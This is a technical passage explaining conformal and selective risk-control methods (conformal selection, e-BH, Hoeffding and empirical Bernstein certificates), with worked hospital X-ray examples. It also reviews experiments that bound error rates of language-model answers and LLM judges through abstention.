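The researchers also applied the conformal formula to these mistakes. With four mistakes in 100 cases, the bound on how often the software accepts a wrong answer is (1 + 4)/101, or about 5%. The true rate of wrong answers could therefore be up to about 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate. A system with a measured hallucination rate of 5% might give wrong answers to as many as 10% of all questions, and if it answered only half of the questions, 20% of its answers could be wrong.

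*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, also uses the word and applies the same formula to a "hallucination" loss. It limits omissions too, but this involves tuning two settings instead of one, so it needs a different procedure.

### A bound for the threshold actually in use

As the earlier example with 999 cases showed, the threshold from a particular calibration set can have an MDR above α. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe several ways to limit the chance of this when the cases are independent.

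Markov's inequality limits the chance that the chosen threshold has an MDR of α/δ or more to at most δ, without any change to the rule. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the chance of an MDR of 50% or more is at most 10%, a guarantee too weak to be useful.

Splitting the calibration data gives a better limit. The hospital could divide its cases into three equal parts, apply the standard rule to each, and use the strictest of the three thresholds. By Markov's inequality, each threshold has at most a 37% chance of giving an MDR above 2.72α. The strictest threshold gives an MDR above this level only if all three do, and since the parts are independent, the chance of that is at most 0.37³, or about 5%. To get an MDR of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to run the rule at α = 1.8%. The researchers left this method out of their experiments because it would make the system abstain too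 often.

The more usual approach adds a safety margin to the average deployed loss in the calibration set. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the condition becomes

average calibration loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

With 1,000 cases and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. At α = 5%, the hospital can allow only 16 units of calibration loss, compared with 49 under the standard rule, and it needs at least 461 cases to deploy anything. If the loss is right-or-wrong, the hospital can use an exact binomial bound instead, which reduces the minimum to 45 cases, compared with 19 under the standard rule.

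## How can the selective risk be guaranteed?

To bound the marginal risk, the hospital adds up the calibration losses below a score and divides by n + 1, which it knows in advance. For the selective risk, it has to divide by the number of reports it deploys. That number varies from batch to batch and depends on the same data as the deployment rule.

Some methods bound the selective deployment risk (SDR), which is an average over hypothetical calibration sets and batches. Others certify a particular threshold, guaranteeing that its risk given deployment is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

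### Why a simple ratio is not enough

The hospital cannot guarantee the selective risk by simply picking the highest threshold at which at most 5% of the accepted calibration reports are wrong. It would be choosing among many noisy error rates, some of which are low by luck. For example, suppose the score is useless, so that 10% of reports are wrong at any threshold. There is still a 35% chance that the ten lowest-scoring calibration reports are all correct. A threshold that accepts only those ten would then meet the 5% limit with no observed errors, although its true error rate is twice the target.

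The marginal rule avoids this problem because the total deployed loss can only grow as the threshold rises, whereas the average loss per deployed report can go up or down.

Selection can also break exchangeability. If the hospital sets the cutoff from calibration scores alone, the accepted calibration reports helped to set it, but the accepted new reports did not. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) studies prediction sets for cases that have passed such a selection. It adds that batches are more complicated because every new case's p-value uses the same calibration data.

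A stricter marginal target is a poor substitute for a selective guarantee. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tested this on a set of molecules of which only 3% were active against HIV. They selected every molecule that a conformal method with 90% coverage labelled as active. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, because if 10% of all molecules are wrongly selected and at most 3% are rightly selected, at least 10 in 13 selections are wrong. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selections were wrong.

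### Conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Jin and Candès solved the problem for right-or-wrong losses with a method called conformal selection, which Gui and colleagues later applied to X-ray reports. Each new report gets a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration reports that score no higher) / (n + 1)

This is the left side of the marginal check from the previous section. The marginal rule deploys a report if p ≤ α. Conformal selection instead passes all m p-values in a batch to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts them from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

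k-th smallest p-value ≤ α · k/m

The hospital deploys the k reports with the smallest p-values. These make up a share k/m of the batch, so the cutoff is α times the deployment rate. This is another form of the earlier identity, in which keeping the risk given deployment at α requires a marginal risk of at most α times the deployment rate.

For example, a hospital has a batch of ten reports and 99 calibration cases, with α = 10%. The p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the hospital used one of these values as its cutoff, the expected number of wrong reports deployed per batch would be at most about ten times that value. Dividing this bound by the number of reports deployed gives an estimate of the share that are wrong.

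| Rank k | p-value | Cutoff α · k/m | Estimated share wrong, 10p/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 33% |
| 7 to 10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 50% or more |

The largest rank that meets its cutoff is 4, so the selective procedure deploys four reports. The marginal rule has a fixed cutoff of 0.10 and deploys five. The Bonferroni correction uses a cutoff of α/m = 0.01 for every report and deploys two.

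Whether the hospital deploys a report now depends on the rest of the batch. If the sixth p-value were 0.06 instead of 0.2, it would meet the cutoff at rank 6, and the hospital would deploy six reports, including the one it had just withheld. If the other nine reports all had p-values above 0.5, the hospital would withhold the report with a p-value of 0.03, because its cutoff would be 0.01.

### Why the p-values can be used together

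An ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time *if* the hypothesis is true. A conformal p-value has a different property:

P(report is wrong and p ≤ t) ≤ t

In an example from Jin and Candès, more than 9% of the cases that should not be selected have a p-value below 0.05. This is not a problem here, because the SDR also counts only reports that are both wrong and deployed.

The p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few low-scoring wrong reports, every p-value in the batch is too small. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the worst kinds of dependence can inflate the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's false discovery rate (FDR) by a factor of about log m for m tests, or nearly 7 for 1,000 tests. Conformal p-values have a milder, positive dependence, in which they tend to rise and fall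 together. Jin and Candès used this to prove that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below α for independent data. They proved this separately for exchangeable data, such as molecules drawn from a library without replacement.

On the HIV data, the FDR, averaged over 100 random splits, almost exactly matched targets between 11% and 30%. The method also found many more of the active molecules than the Bonferroni correction did.

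Part of this accuracy comes from counting only wrong calibration cases in the p-value. The general method of Jin and Candès allows other counts, including ones in which some good cases also raise the p-value. These are valid but tend to leave some of the error allowance unused.

A small calibration set can prevent any deployment. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the hospital can deploy k of m reports only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α · k/m. With 99 calibration cases, 1,000 new scans and α = 5%, it must deploy at least 200 reports or none. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes earlier work that combines this minimum with FDR control to bound the chance of making any true discovery.

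### Graded losses and the e-BH procedure

For graded losses, Bai and Jin replace the p-values with the risk-adjusted e-values from the previous section, for which E[L · e] ≤ 1. They pass the batch's e-values to the *e-BH procedure*, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, devised for ordinary hypothesis tests. It finds the largest k for which at least k outputs have

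e ≥ m / (α · k)

and deploys those outputs. As more outputs qualify, each of them needs less evidence.

The proof that this bounds the SDR is short. Let R be the number of outputs deployed.

1. If the hospital deploys output j, then eⱼ ≥ m/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ α · eⱼ/m. Multiplying by the loss gives Lⱼψⱼ/R ≤ (α/m) · Lⱼeⱼ. If the hospital withholds output j, the left side is zero and the inequality still holds.
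2. Adding up the m inequalities and taking expected values gives SDR ≤ (α/m) · (E[L₁e₁] + … + E[Lₘeₘ]) ≤ α.

The first step removes the random denominator because the cutoff for e is inversely proportional to R. The second step uses only the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the e-values can depend on one another in any way. For ordinary e-values, *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) uses a similar argument to prove a slightly stronger bound, α times the share of hypotheses that are true nulls.

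Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to 1/e. Conformal selection is also a special case of e-BH. In the ten-report batch, the final cutoff was 0.04. If the four deployed reports are given an e-value of 1/0.04 = 25 and the others zero, e-BH selects the same four reports, because selecting four requires each to have an e-value of at least 10/(0.1 · 4) = 25.

Any valid e-value gives the guarantee, but the choice of e-value strongly affects how many reports can be deployed. Wang and Ramdas mention a simple conversion from p-values, e = 1/√p − 1. For the ten reports, the largest e-value it gives is 9. Deploying one report would require an e-value of 100, deploying two would require 50, and so on. The converted values fall far short each time, so the hospital would deploy nothing.

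### How Bai and Jin build the e-values

The e-value has the same form as in the marginal case: n + 1 divided by the total loss at or below a threshold t, including the new report's, or zero if the new report scores above t. Only the choice of threshold changes. Bai and Jin take the highest t for which

(total loss at or below t / (n + 1)) ÷ ((1 + number of other new reports at or below t) / m) ≤ γ

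The first bracket estimates the MDR and the second estimates the deployment rate, so the whole expression estimates the risk given deployment. The tuning parameter γ is normally just below α. The 1 in the second bracket stands for the new report and is included even if that report scores above t. As a result, swapping the new report with a calibration case leaves the threshold unchanged, which is the symmetry the proof requires.

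The hospital again keeps the smallest e-value over all possible losses of the new report, but it can no longer find it by assuming a loss of 1. A smaller assumed loss can give a smaller e-value, because it can let the threshold rise far enough to include more calibration losses.

With ten new reports, 99 calibration cases and α = γ = 10%, the condition simplifies to requiring that the total loss at or below t be no more than the number of new reports at or below t. Calibration losses up to the fourth new report add up to 2.6. Two more calibration cases, each with a loss of 0.95, score between the fourth and fifth new reports. No threshold above the fifth report meets the condition.

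- If one of the four lowest-scoring reports has an assumed loss of 1, the threshold can reach the fourth report (3.6 ≤ 4) but not the fifth (5.5 > 5). The e-value is 100/3.6, or about 27.8.
- If its assumed loss is 0.5, the threshold can reach the fifth report (5 ≤ 5), and the e-value falls to 100/5 = 20.

The hospital keeps the smaller value, so each of the four reports has an e-value of 20. The other six have e-values of zero. Deploying four reports requires each to have an e-value of at least 25, so the hospital deploys none.

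The search is unnecessary when the loss is 0 for a right report and 1 for a wrong one. If the report is right, L · e is zero whatever the e-value, so only a loss of 1 needs checking. Bai and Jin proved that with this shortcut and γ = α, their method selects the same outputs as conformal selection.

### Randomised boosting

*Boosting* gives the four reports in this example a chance of deployment proportional to how close they come to the cutoff. Before running e-BH, the hospital divides each e-value by a random number ξ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If all reports share one draw, the boosted e-values reach 25 whenever ξ ≤ 20/25, so the hospital deploys the four reports with 80% probability. If each report has its own draw, the hospital may deploy only some of them.

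With separate draws, only the first step of the proof changes. Suppose everything is fixed except the draw for output j, and let R′ be the number of deployments if output j is among them. The chance of deploying output j is then at most α · eⱼ · R′/m. Dividing by R′ gives α · eⱼ/m, the same limit as before. Bai and Jin proved that the SDR also stays within α when all outputs share one draw. Boosting never removes an output that e-BH would deploy without it.

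The drawback is that two hospitals with identical data can make different decisions. A hospital also has to accept its first draw, because redrawing until enough reports pass would invalidate the guarantee. Boosting doesn't change Bai and Jin's marginal rule with γ = α, where an output's e-value either reaches the cutoff on its own or is zero.

### Certifying a threshold

Conformal selection and e-BH compute a new cutoff for each batch. A hospital might prefer to calibrate once, fix a threshold and use it on each scan as it arrives. It would then want to know whether this particular threshold controls the selective risk.

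Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, search for such a threshold by repeated halving. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search tries 13 thresholds. At each one, the method counts the errors among the accepted cases and solves for the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

P(Binomial(number accepted, b) ≤ errors observed) = δ/13

The true error rate then exceeds b with a probability of at most δ/13, and the 13 probabilities add up to at most δ. If a threshold is chosen in advance, the accepted cases are independent draws from the population that it accepts, so the calculation can treat their number as given, even though this denominator is random.

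In a test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a target of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the method accepted 79% of new images and misclassified 0.92% of those. But the stated confidence of 99.9% looks too high. The calibration half had about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 0.99%. The proof also assumes that each threshold was chosen in advance, but the search picks later thresholds based on the errors at earlier ones.

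In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid the second problem by fixing the list of thresholds before looking at the calibration losses. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above α, and they certify the threshold if they reject the hypothesis. With N thresholds, the hospital could run each test at level δ/N, but this becomes very strict for a long list.

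*Fixed-sequence testing* is usually better. The hospital starts with the threshold that looks safest in principle, moves towards looser ones, and stops at the first one that fails. It can use the full δ for every test, because it can certify an unsound threshold only if the first unsound one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

The starting threshold should be chosen with care, because a very strict one accepts too few cases to support a guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, α = 15% and δ = 10%, and left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. At these settings, a threshold that accepts 14 images fails even with no errors, since 0.85¹⁴ is just above 10%, while one that accepts 25 can pass with one error. At α = 5%, the minimum of 45 cases from the previous section applies to accepted cases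 alone, so a hospital that deploys a tenth of its reports needs about 450 calibration cases.

### Removing the ratio

The binomial calculation works only for right-or-wrong losses. For graded losses, the hospital can use the form of the selective limit that has no division:

E[ψ · (L − α)] ≤ 0

This is a limit on an ordinary average, with one number from each calibration case. A withheld report contributes 0, a harmless deployed report contributes −α, and a fully harmful deployed report contributes 1 − α. At α = 5%, 19 harmless deployed reports offset one fully harmful one. Because the hospital divides the sum by the fixed number of calibration cases, n, it can apply standard bounds for averages.

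For example, suppose a hospital has 10,000 calibration cases and deploys 3,000 of the reports, of which 60 are wrong. The sum is 60 · 0.95 − 2,940 · 0.05 = −90, and the average is −0.009. To certify a 5% limit with 90% confidence, the hospital adds a margin of error to the average and checks that the result is at most zero.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* has a version that keeps the ratio and bounds its numerator and denominator separately. Applied to this example with a single threshold, it gives an upper limit of 2.0% on the share of inputs that are deployed and wrong, and a lower limit of 28.6% on the deployment rate. The ratio of these limits is 6.8%, which fails the 5% target although only 2% of the deployed reports were wrong. The ratio is this high because it combines the worst case for the numerator with the worst case for the denominator, even though the two may not occur together.

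The same paper has another version that outputs sets of candidate labels. It includes the new input's score when setting the acceptance cutoff, which keeps the accepted cases exchangeable. It then enlarges the label sets until their expected loss among accepted inputs is at most α. The guarantee holds in expectation, without a δ, but the hospital has to recompute the cutoff for every new input, and the output may list several diagnoses instead of one.

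In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the two versions performed almost identically. With a 10% target and 70% of images accepted, the version with separate bounds had a measured risk of about 9.6%. With 10,000 calibration images, the correction in the published formula should have kept the risk to about 8%, so the experiments may have used a smaller correction. Using separate bounds is therefore probably more conservative than the results suggest.

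### Why a low deployment rate widens the margin

The expected value of ψ · (L − α) is the deployment rate times the difference between the risk given deployment and α. Dividing a margin on this average by the deployment rate therefore gives a margin on the risk given deployment. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers being averaged, so its margin on the average stays the same however few reports the hospital deploys. Halving the deployment rate thus doubles the margin on the risk given deployment.

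An *empirical Bernstein bound* also uses the measured variance. Withheld reports contribute zero, so the variance shrinks as the deployment rate falls, which partly offsets the effect of dividing by that rate. The table shows the margins for 10,000 calibration cases at 90% confidence, if 2% of the deployed reports are wrong and the target is 5%.

| Deployment rate | Deployed calibration reports | Hoeffding margin (percentage points) | Empirical Bernstein margin (percentage points) |
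|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 500 | 21.5 | 3.0 |

The observed 2% is 3 percentage points below the target. The empirical Bernstein bound certifies the threshold in all three rows, though only barely in the last, while Hoeffding's inequality certifies it in none. At a deployment rate of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality couldn't certify a 5% target even if every deployed report were correct.

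*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* builds on this idea. For each setting in a list fixed in advance, the method computes an upper bound on the average of ψ · (L − α) and a lower bound on the deployment rate. It keeps the settings whose bounds meet both the risk target and a minimum deployment rate, then picks the one with the highest guaranteed utility, defined as the value of the deployed outputs minus a penalty for each abstention. If no setting qualifies, it reports that the task is infeasible. The confidence levels account for every setting in the list, so the hospital can choose the best one without weakening the guarantee.

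If π is the minimum deployment rate, the main part of the risk margin grows in proportion to 1/√π, compared with 1/π under Hoeffding's inequality. The 1/√π rate is about the best we can expect, since only roughly n · π deployed cases carry information about the risk. The proof also requires a large calibration set. With 35 candidate settings, δ = 10% and a minimum deployment rate of 5%, the hospital needs about 6,000 cases.

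In an image-segmentation test on the COCO data set, the method could certify acceptance rates 22 percentage points beyond the range a Hoeffding-based method could certify. On the ADE20K data set, with a right-or-wrong loss, the Hoeffding-based method did better. The joint certificate has to spread its allowance for error over several bounds and the whole list of settings, which can loosen the certificate more than the variance bound tightens it.

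### An average over batches or a sound threshold

Suppose 100 hospitals each collect their own calibration set and use conformal selection or e-BH with α = 5%. The expected average loss among deployed reports is then at most 5%, averaged over hospitals and batches. That might satisfy a regulator who oversees all 100, but an individual hospital could still have an unlucky calibration set and do worse than 5% for as long as it uses that set.

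If the hospitals instead certify their thresholds with α = 5% and δ = 10%, on average at most ten of the 100 will have a threshold whose risk given deployment is above 5%. The others can use their thresholds on every scan, one at a time, as long as the distribution of scans stays the same. The certificate doesn't limit how high the risk can be at the hospitals whose thresholds exceed 5%. In the worst case, the average risk over the 100 hospitals would be 0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 100% = 14.5%, so a high-probability certificate does not imply an expected-value guarantee at the same α.

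The error rate also varies from batch to batch, even when the threshold is sound. If exactly 5% of deployed reports are wrong on average and the hospital deploys 40, there is about a 5% chance that five or more are wrong.

Except for the version that recomputes its cutoff for every input, the certificates covered here also need independent calibration cases. Conformal selection and e-BH need only exchangeable cases, but they require the hospital to collect a batch of reports before deciding on any of them.

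## How much can be deployed under each guarantee, and which outputs first?

When new inputs resemble the calibration data, both guarantees hold in practice. The marginal rule uses nearly all of its error allowance even with a small calibration set, while the selective rule needs more data or randomised boosting to do the same. The number of outputs deployed depends at least as much on the model and the score as on the guarantee. If some outputs are worth more than others, the order in which they should be deployed also depends on the guarantee.

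### Three applications with both guarantees

Bai and Jin ran both of their methods on drug, intensive-care and X-ray data, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

One of the four drug data sets has 906 compounds. About 360 were used to train the predictors and about 270 for calibration, and the method selected from the rest. The loss is zero for an active compound and equals the synthetic accessibility score for an inactive one. This score estimates from the chemical structure how hard a compound is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). In one example, the target was an average loss of 1 per selected compound, and the selection stayed below it. If every inactive compound scored 3, that target would allow one in three selected compounds to be inactive. Both risks stayed within their targets on this data set, even though the researchers had changed the mix of molecular weights among the new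 compounds and had to estimate a correction for it.

The intensive-care experiment used 10,000 hospital records: 5,000 to train a model that predicts how long a patient will stay, 3,000 to train the score, 1,000 for calibration, and 1,000 to stand in for new patients. The loss was the squared error, so a prediction off by four days counts 16 times as much as one off by one day. Both methods stayed close to their targets.

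In a partly synthetic version, 50 patients await predictions each day. Bai and Jin add up the squared errors of the predictions the hospital uses that day and divide by 50. This daily figure also stayed close to its target. If the hospital uses only ten of the 50 predictions, their average squared error could be five times the target.

In the X-ray experiment, each missed finding added one point to the loss and each false alarm added half a point, judged against the expert's labels. With only 100 calibration cases and a 5% target (after rescaling the loss to run from 0 to 1), the selective method without boosting has to deploy at least 40 of the 200 new reports or none. Bai and Jin still found tight control of both risks and a useful number of deployed reports.

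Boosting made little difference to the amount deployed in the hospital experiments. In intensive care, the boosted and unboosted versions deployed similar numbers of predictions, and boosting mainly moved the realised risk closer to the target. In the X-ray experiment, the boosted versions earned slightly more, but the unboosted version earned nearly as much with a lower error. For the drug data, the version in which all outputs share one random draw usually selected the most compounds.

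### Simulations with known answers

Bai and Jin simulated data from two processes and paired each with three kinds of graded loss. Each run had 1,000 calibration cases and 100 new inputs, and the targets ranged from 5% to 50%.

The marginal method's realised risk was close to its target in all six settings. The selective method's risk also stayed within its target, but without boosting it was often well below the target. Both forms of boosting closed most of this gap and increased the number of outputs deployed.

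Bai and Jin traced the unused allowance by varying the loss from smooth to nearly binary (right or wrong) and using 100, 300 or 1,000 calibration cases. Neither change visibly affected the marginal method, but the selective method came closer to its target as the loss became more binary or the calibration set grew.

This fits the earlier example in which four reports just missed the e-BH cutoff because the new output's loss was unknown. With a larger calibration set, one unknown loss matters less, so these shortfalls shrink.

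### Rules based on concentration inequalities

The simulations also included rules that add a safety margin to the measured risk. These rules deployed far less because their margins are large. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin that holds for 101 thresholds at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, that margin is 6.2 percentage points, so the rule can't deploy anything at a 5% target. Another uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of thresholds can fit random noise, and its margin is more than 11.6 points. The marginal rule adds only 1/1,001, or 0.1 points, for the unknown loss.

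The problem is worse for the selective risk, because the Hoeffding rule needs a margin of 6.4 points on both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Even a rule that deployed every output and incurred no losses would have a bound of 6.9%.

The comparison makes a high-probability guarantee look more restrictive than it is. These rules certify a threshold instead of controlling an average, and their Hoeffding margin for the marginal risk is wider than necessary. The total deployed loss can only grow as the threshold rises, so the single-threshold margin of 3.4 points from the earlier example is enough.

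With more data and a suitable bound, the difference nearly disappears. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested several rules on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where other people saw them that day. They set a target MDR of 10% and calibrated on 3,200 questions. The standard marginal rule had an MDR of 8.2% on new questions. A rule using the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which suits losses that are always 0 or 1, had 8.6%. A rule using an empirical Bernstein bound, which doesn't exploit that restriction, had only 4.1%, and 0.1% with 900 calibration questions.

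The results for the Hoeffding–Bentkus rule are less convincing at smaller sample sizes. With 300 questions, its average MDR was 11.4%, although a valid high-probability bound should rarely let the risk exceed 10%. At 3,200 questions, theory also predicts a small reduction in deployment, since the margin should be only about one percentage point.

For the selective risk, the choice of bound matters most when few outputs qualify. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* reports that its risk bounds on ImageNet were about ten times tighter than those of a comparable valid method, but the advantage vanished at the highest acceptance rates. The paper also gives a formula for predicting when its bound will be tighter than the Hoeffding bound, based on the average loss, the variance and the share of accepted cases. A hospital could use this formula to check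 in advance whether its case resembles ADE20K, where the method gained nothing.

### What language models could deploy

Three sets of experiments from 2024 measured deployment rates for language models. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limited the marginal risk of Gemini Pro on the Temporal Sequences puzzles. Gui and colleagues limited the SDR on trivia questions answered by two open models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used language models to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Their method certifies thresholds for the risk given deployment, counting a judgement as an error if human annotators prefer the other answer.

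The table puts these results on a common scale.

| Task and score | Limit | Share deployed | Errors per 100 inputs | Errors per 100 deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, expected number of matching answers | MDR 10% | 88% | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Puzzles, simple count of matching answers | MDR 10% | 89% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Puzzles, probability of the answer's text | MDR 10% | 78% | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Trivia, LLaMA-2-13B-chat | SDR 5% | about 39% | about 2 | about 5 |
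| Judging chatbots, looser limit | Risk given deployment 20% | 78% | 15.4 | 19.8 |
| Judging chatbots, stricter limit | Risk given deployment 15% | 61% | 9.0 | 14.8 |

The third row shows the gap between the guarantees in real data. The system met its marginal target of 10%, but 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. The gap is small because the model's error rate without abstention was not far above 12%, so the rule only had to withhold a modest share of the answers.

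For the trivia questions, Gui and colleagues report power, the share of right answers that the method selects. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong, and at a 5% limit the method selected half of the right ones. Out of 500 answers, that is about 187 right ones and 10 wrong ones, together 39% of the total.

The same model would deploy more under a 5% MDR limit. The 39% include only two of the five errors allowed per 100 questions. About 38% of the remaining answers are wrong. Even if the score couldn't rank those answers at all, the system could use the three spare errors to give another eight answers per 100 questions, for a total of 47%. If the score could partly rank them, the system could give more.

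None of these language models is current. The X-ray model, which Bai and Jin took from Gui and colleagues, is older still and uses GPT-2 to write the text. With better models, more outputs should be deployable on the same tasks, as the comparison between the two trivia models suggests. Half of OPT's answers were wrong, and the method selected almost none of OPT's answers at a 5% limit.

### A better score allows more deployment

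The first and third rows of the table use the same model, questions and rule, but different scores. One score uses the agreement among sampled answers, as described earlier, and the other is how likely the model was to write that answer. With almost the same MDR, the system abstained on 22% of questions when it used the likelihood score and 12% when it used the agreement score.

The advantage depends on the task. Many of the puzzle answers are long, and the probability of a long text depends heavily on its length and wording. On trivia questions with short answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the two scores performed about equally well.

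Asking a model whether its own answer is right is a poor substitute for calibration. Gui and colleagues selected every answer that the model rated as having at least a 1 − α chance of being right. The error rate exceeded the target, yet this approach selected fewer of the right answers than their own method did. Measures of similarity among 20 sampled answers predicted errors better than the model's self-assessment.

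They also found that a few hundred labelled cases were enough for a useful score and threshold, and that increasing the number from 500 to 2,000 helped only slightly. This was also true for X-ray reports, which they counted as good if at least 12 of the 14 labels matched the expert's. However, the method selected a smaller share of the good reports than of the correct trivia answers.

A better score can also cost more to compute. Jung and colleagues show a judge several examples of human preferences, repeat this with different examples as if asking different annotators, and use the average as the confidence. At the stricter limit in the table, the system judged 60.9% of the pairs with one simulated annotator and 63.2% with five, but the bill for the paid models rose more than fourfold.

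The same system saves money by trying cheap models first. It starts with Mistral-7B, passes a pair to GPT-3.5 if Mistral isn't confident enough, and passes it to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't either. With five simulated annotators, GPT-4 made 17.5% of the judgements. At this limit, Mistral alone could not judge any pairs, and GPT-3.5 alone could judge about 40%.

The system's choice of which pairs to withhold seems sensible, because those pairs were also harder for people. When the researchers collected several human opinions on each pair, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on those it withheld.

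### What certification costs

Jung and colleagues also measured how often a threshold met its target across 1,000 random splits of the data. For summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with people, and each split had 500 calibration cases.

| Method | Share of pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusting its stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
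| GPT-4, threshold with the right error rate on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, certified thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method, the simple ratio criticized in the previous section, met the target in fewer than half of the splits. The certified method met it in nine out of ten, the rate guaranteed by δ = 10%, and judged only two percentage points fewer pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certification, because the certified method also uses two other models.

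The guarantee probably reduces the number of pairs judged by more than these figures suggest. In the chatbot test with an 85% target, the certified method with one simulated annotator averaged 85.2% agreement and met the target in 90.3% of splits. These two results are hard to reconcile because about 300 of the 500 calibration pairs would pass the threshold, and sampling error alone would then make the agreement rate vary by about two percentage points. To meet the target in nine out of ten splits, the method should need an average margin of more than 0.2 points, and a wider margin would mean judging fewer pairs.

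### More calibration data can reduce deployment

When the calibration set is very small, adding cases doesn't steadily increase the amount deployed under a marginal limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues varied the number of calibration cases in the puzzle experiment, with a 10% target and the expected number of matches as the score. The second column follows from the standard rule.

| Calibration questions | Errors allowed below the threshold | Share withheld | Realised MDR |
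|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 15 | 0 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 12% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 1 | 31% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 12% | 8.8% |
| 3,200 | 319 | 12% | 8.2% |

The results for small sets are noisy because they are averages over only 10 draws. With right-or-wrong losses, the number of errors allowed has to be a whole number, and it is zero for both 10 and 15 questions. It is harder to find a threshold with no errors among 15 questions than among 10, so the system withholds more with 15.

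At a 10% target, the best small sizes are therefore 9, 19, 29 and so on. A hospital with 25 cases would deploy more on average if it discarded six at random before looking at their losses. The remaining 19 cases would still be exchangeable with new ones, so the guarantee would hold. With several hundred cases, the effect is negligible.

### Ranking by loss and reward

So far, every deployed output has counted equally. But a correct report on a complicated scan may save a radiologist more time than one on a simple scan, and a chemist may prefer an active compound that differs from those already known. Bai and Jin give each output a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures the value of deploying it, and ask which order of deployment earns the most reward within the risk limit.

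Let l be the expected loss of an output given its input, and r its expected reward. With unlimited data, the best scores are

for an MDR limit: l / r

for an SDR limit: (l − α) / r

The hospital deploys the outputs with the lowest scores first. If all rewards are equal, both formulas rank outputs by expected loss, so the two guarantees differ only in their thresholds.

The first formula is the usual way to allocate a fixed budget. Each deployed output uses l units of the loss allowance and adds r to the reward, so the hospital should first deploy the outputs with the lowest loss per unit of reward.

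Under an SDR limit, the allowance for excess loss depends on which outputs the hospital deploys. An output with expected loss l below α adds α − l to the allowance, while one with l above α uses up l − α. The hospital should therefore deploy every output that adds to the allowance, then use the allowance for the outputs with the lowest excess loss per unit of reward.

Suppose α = 5%. Output A has an expected loss of 0.02 and a reward of 0.2, and output B has an expected loss of 0.08 and a reward of 1.

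| | Output A | Output B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR score, l / r | 0.10 | 0.08 | B |
| SDR score, (l − 0.05) / r | −0.15 | 0.03 | A |

B is riskier, but it yields more value per unit of loss, so it comes first under the marginal rule. It can't come first under the selective rule, because deploying only outputs like B would give an average loss of 8%.

The order matters more when there are many such outputs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are like A and the other 700 are like B, and a hospital can break ties at random.

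| Limit and order | A deployed | B deployed | Total reward | Average loss per deployed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR 5%, by l / r | 0 | 625 | 625 | 8.0% |
| MDR 5%, by l alone | 300 | 550 | 610 | 5.9% |
| SDR 5%, by (l − α) / r | 300 | 300 | 360 | 5.0% |
| SDR 5%, by l / r | 0 | 0 | 0 | none deployed |

Under the MDR limit, ranking outputs by the ratio of loss to reward earns slightly more reward but deploys 225 fewer outputs and leaves out all of the safest ones. Under the SDR limit, no threshold on this ranking would meet the target, because the first outputs deployed would all be like B, and even deploying all 1,000 would give an average loss of 6.2%.

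The selective order also depends on the target α, so a hospital that changes α has to recalculate its scores. As α approaches zero, the selective formula approaches the marginal one. In this example, B ranks above A when α is below 0.5%.

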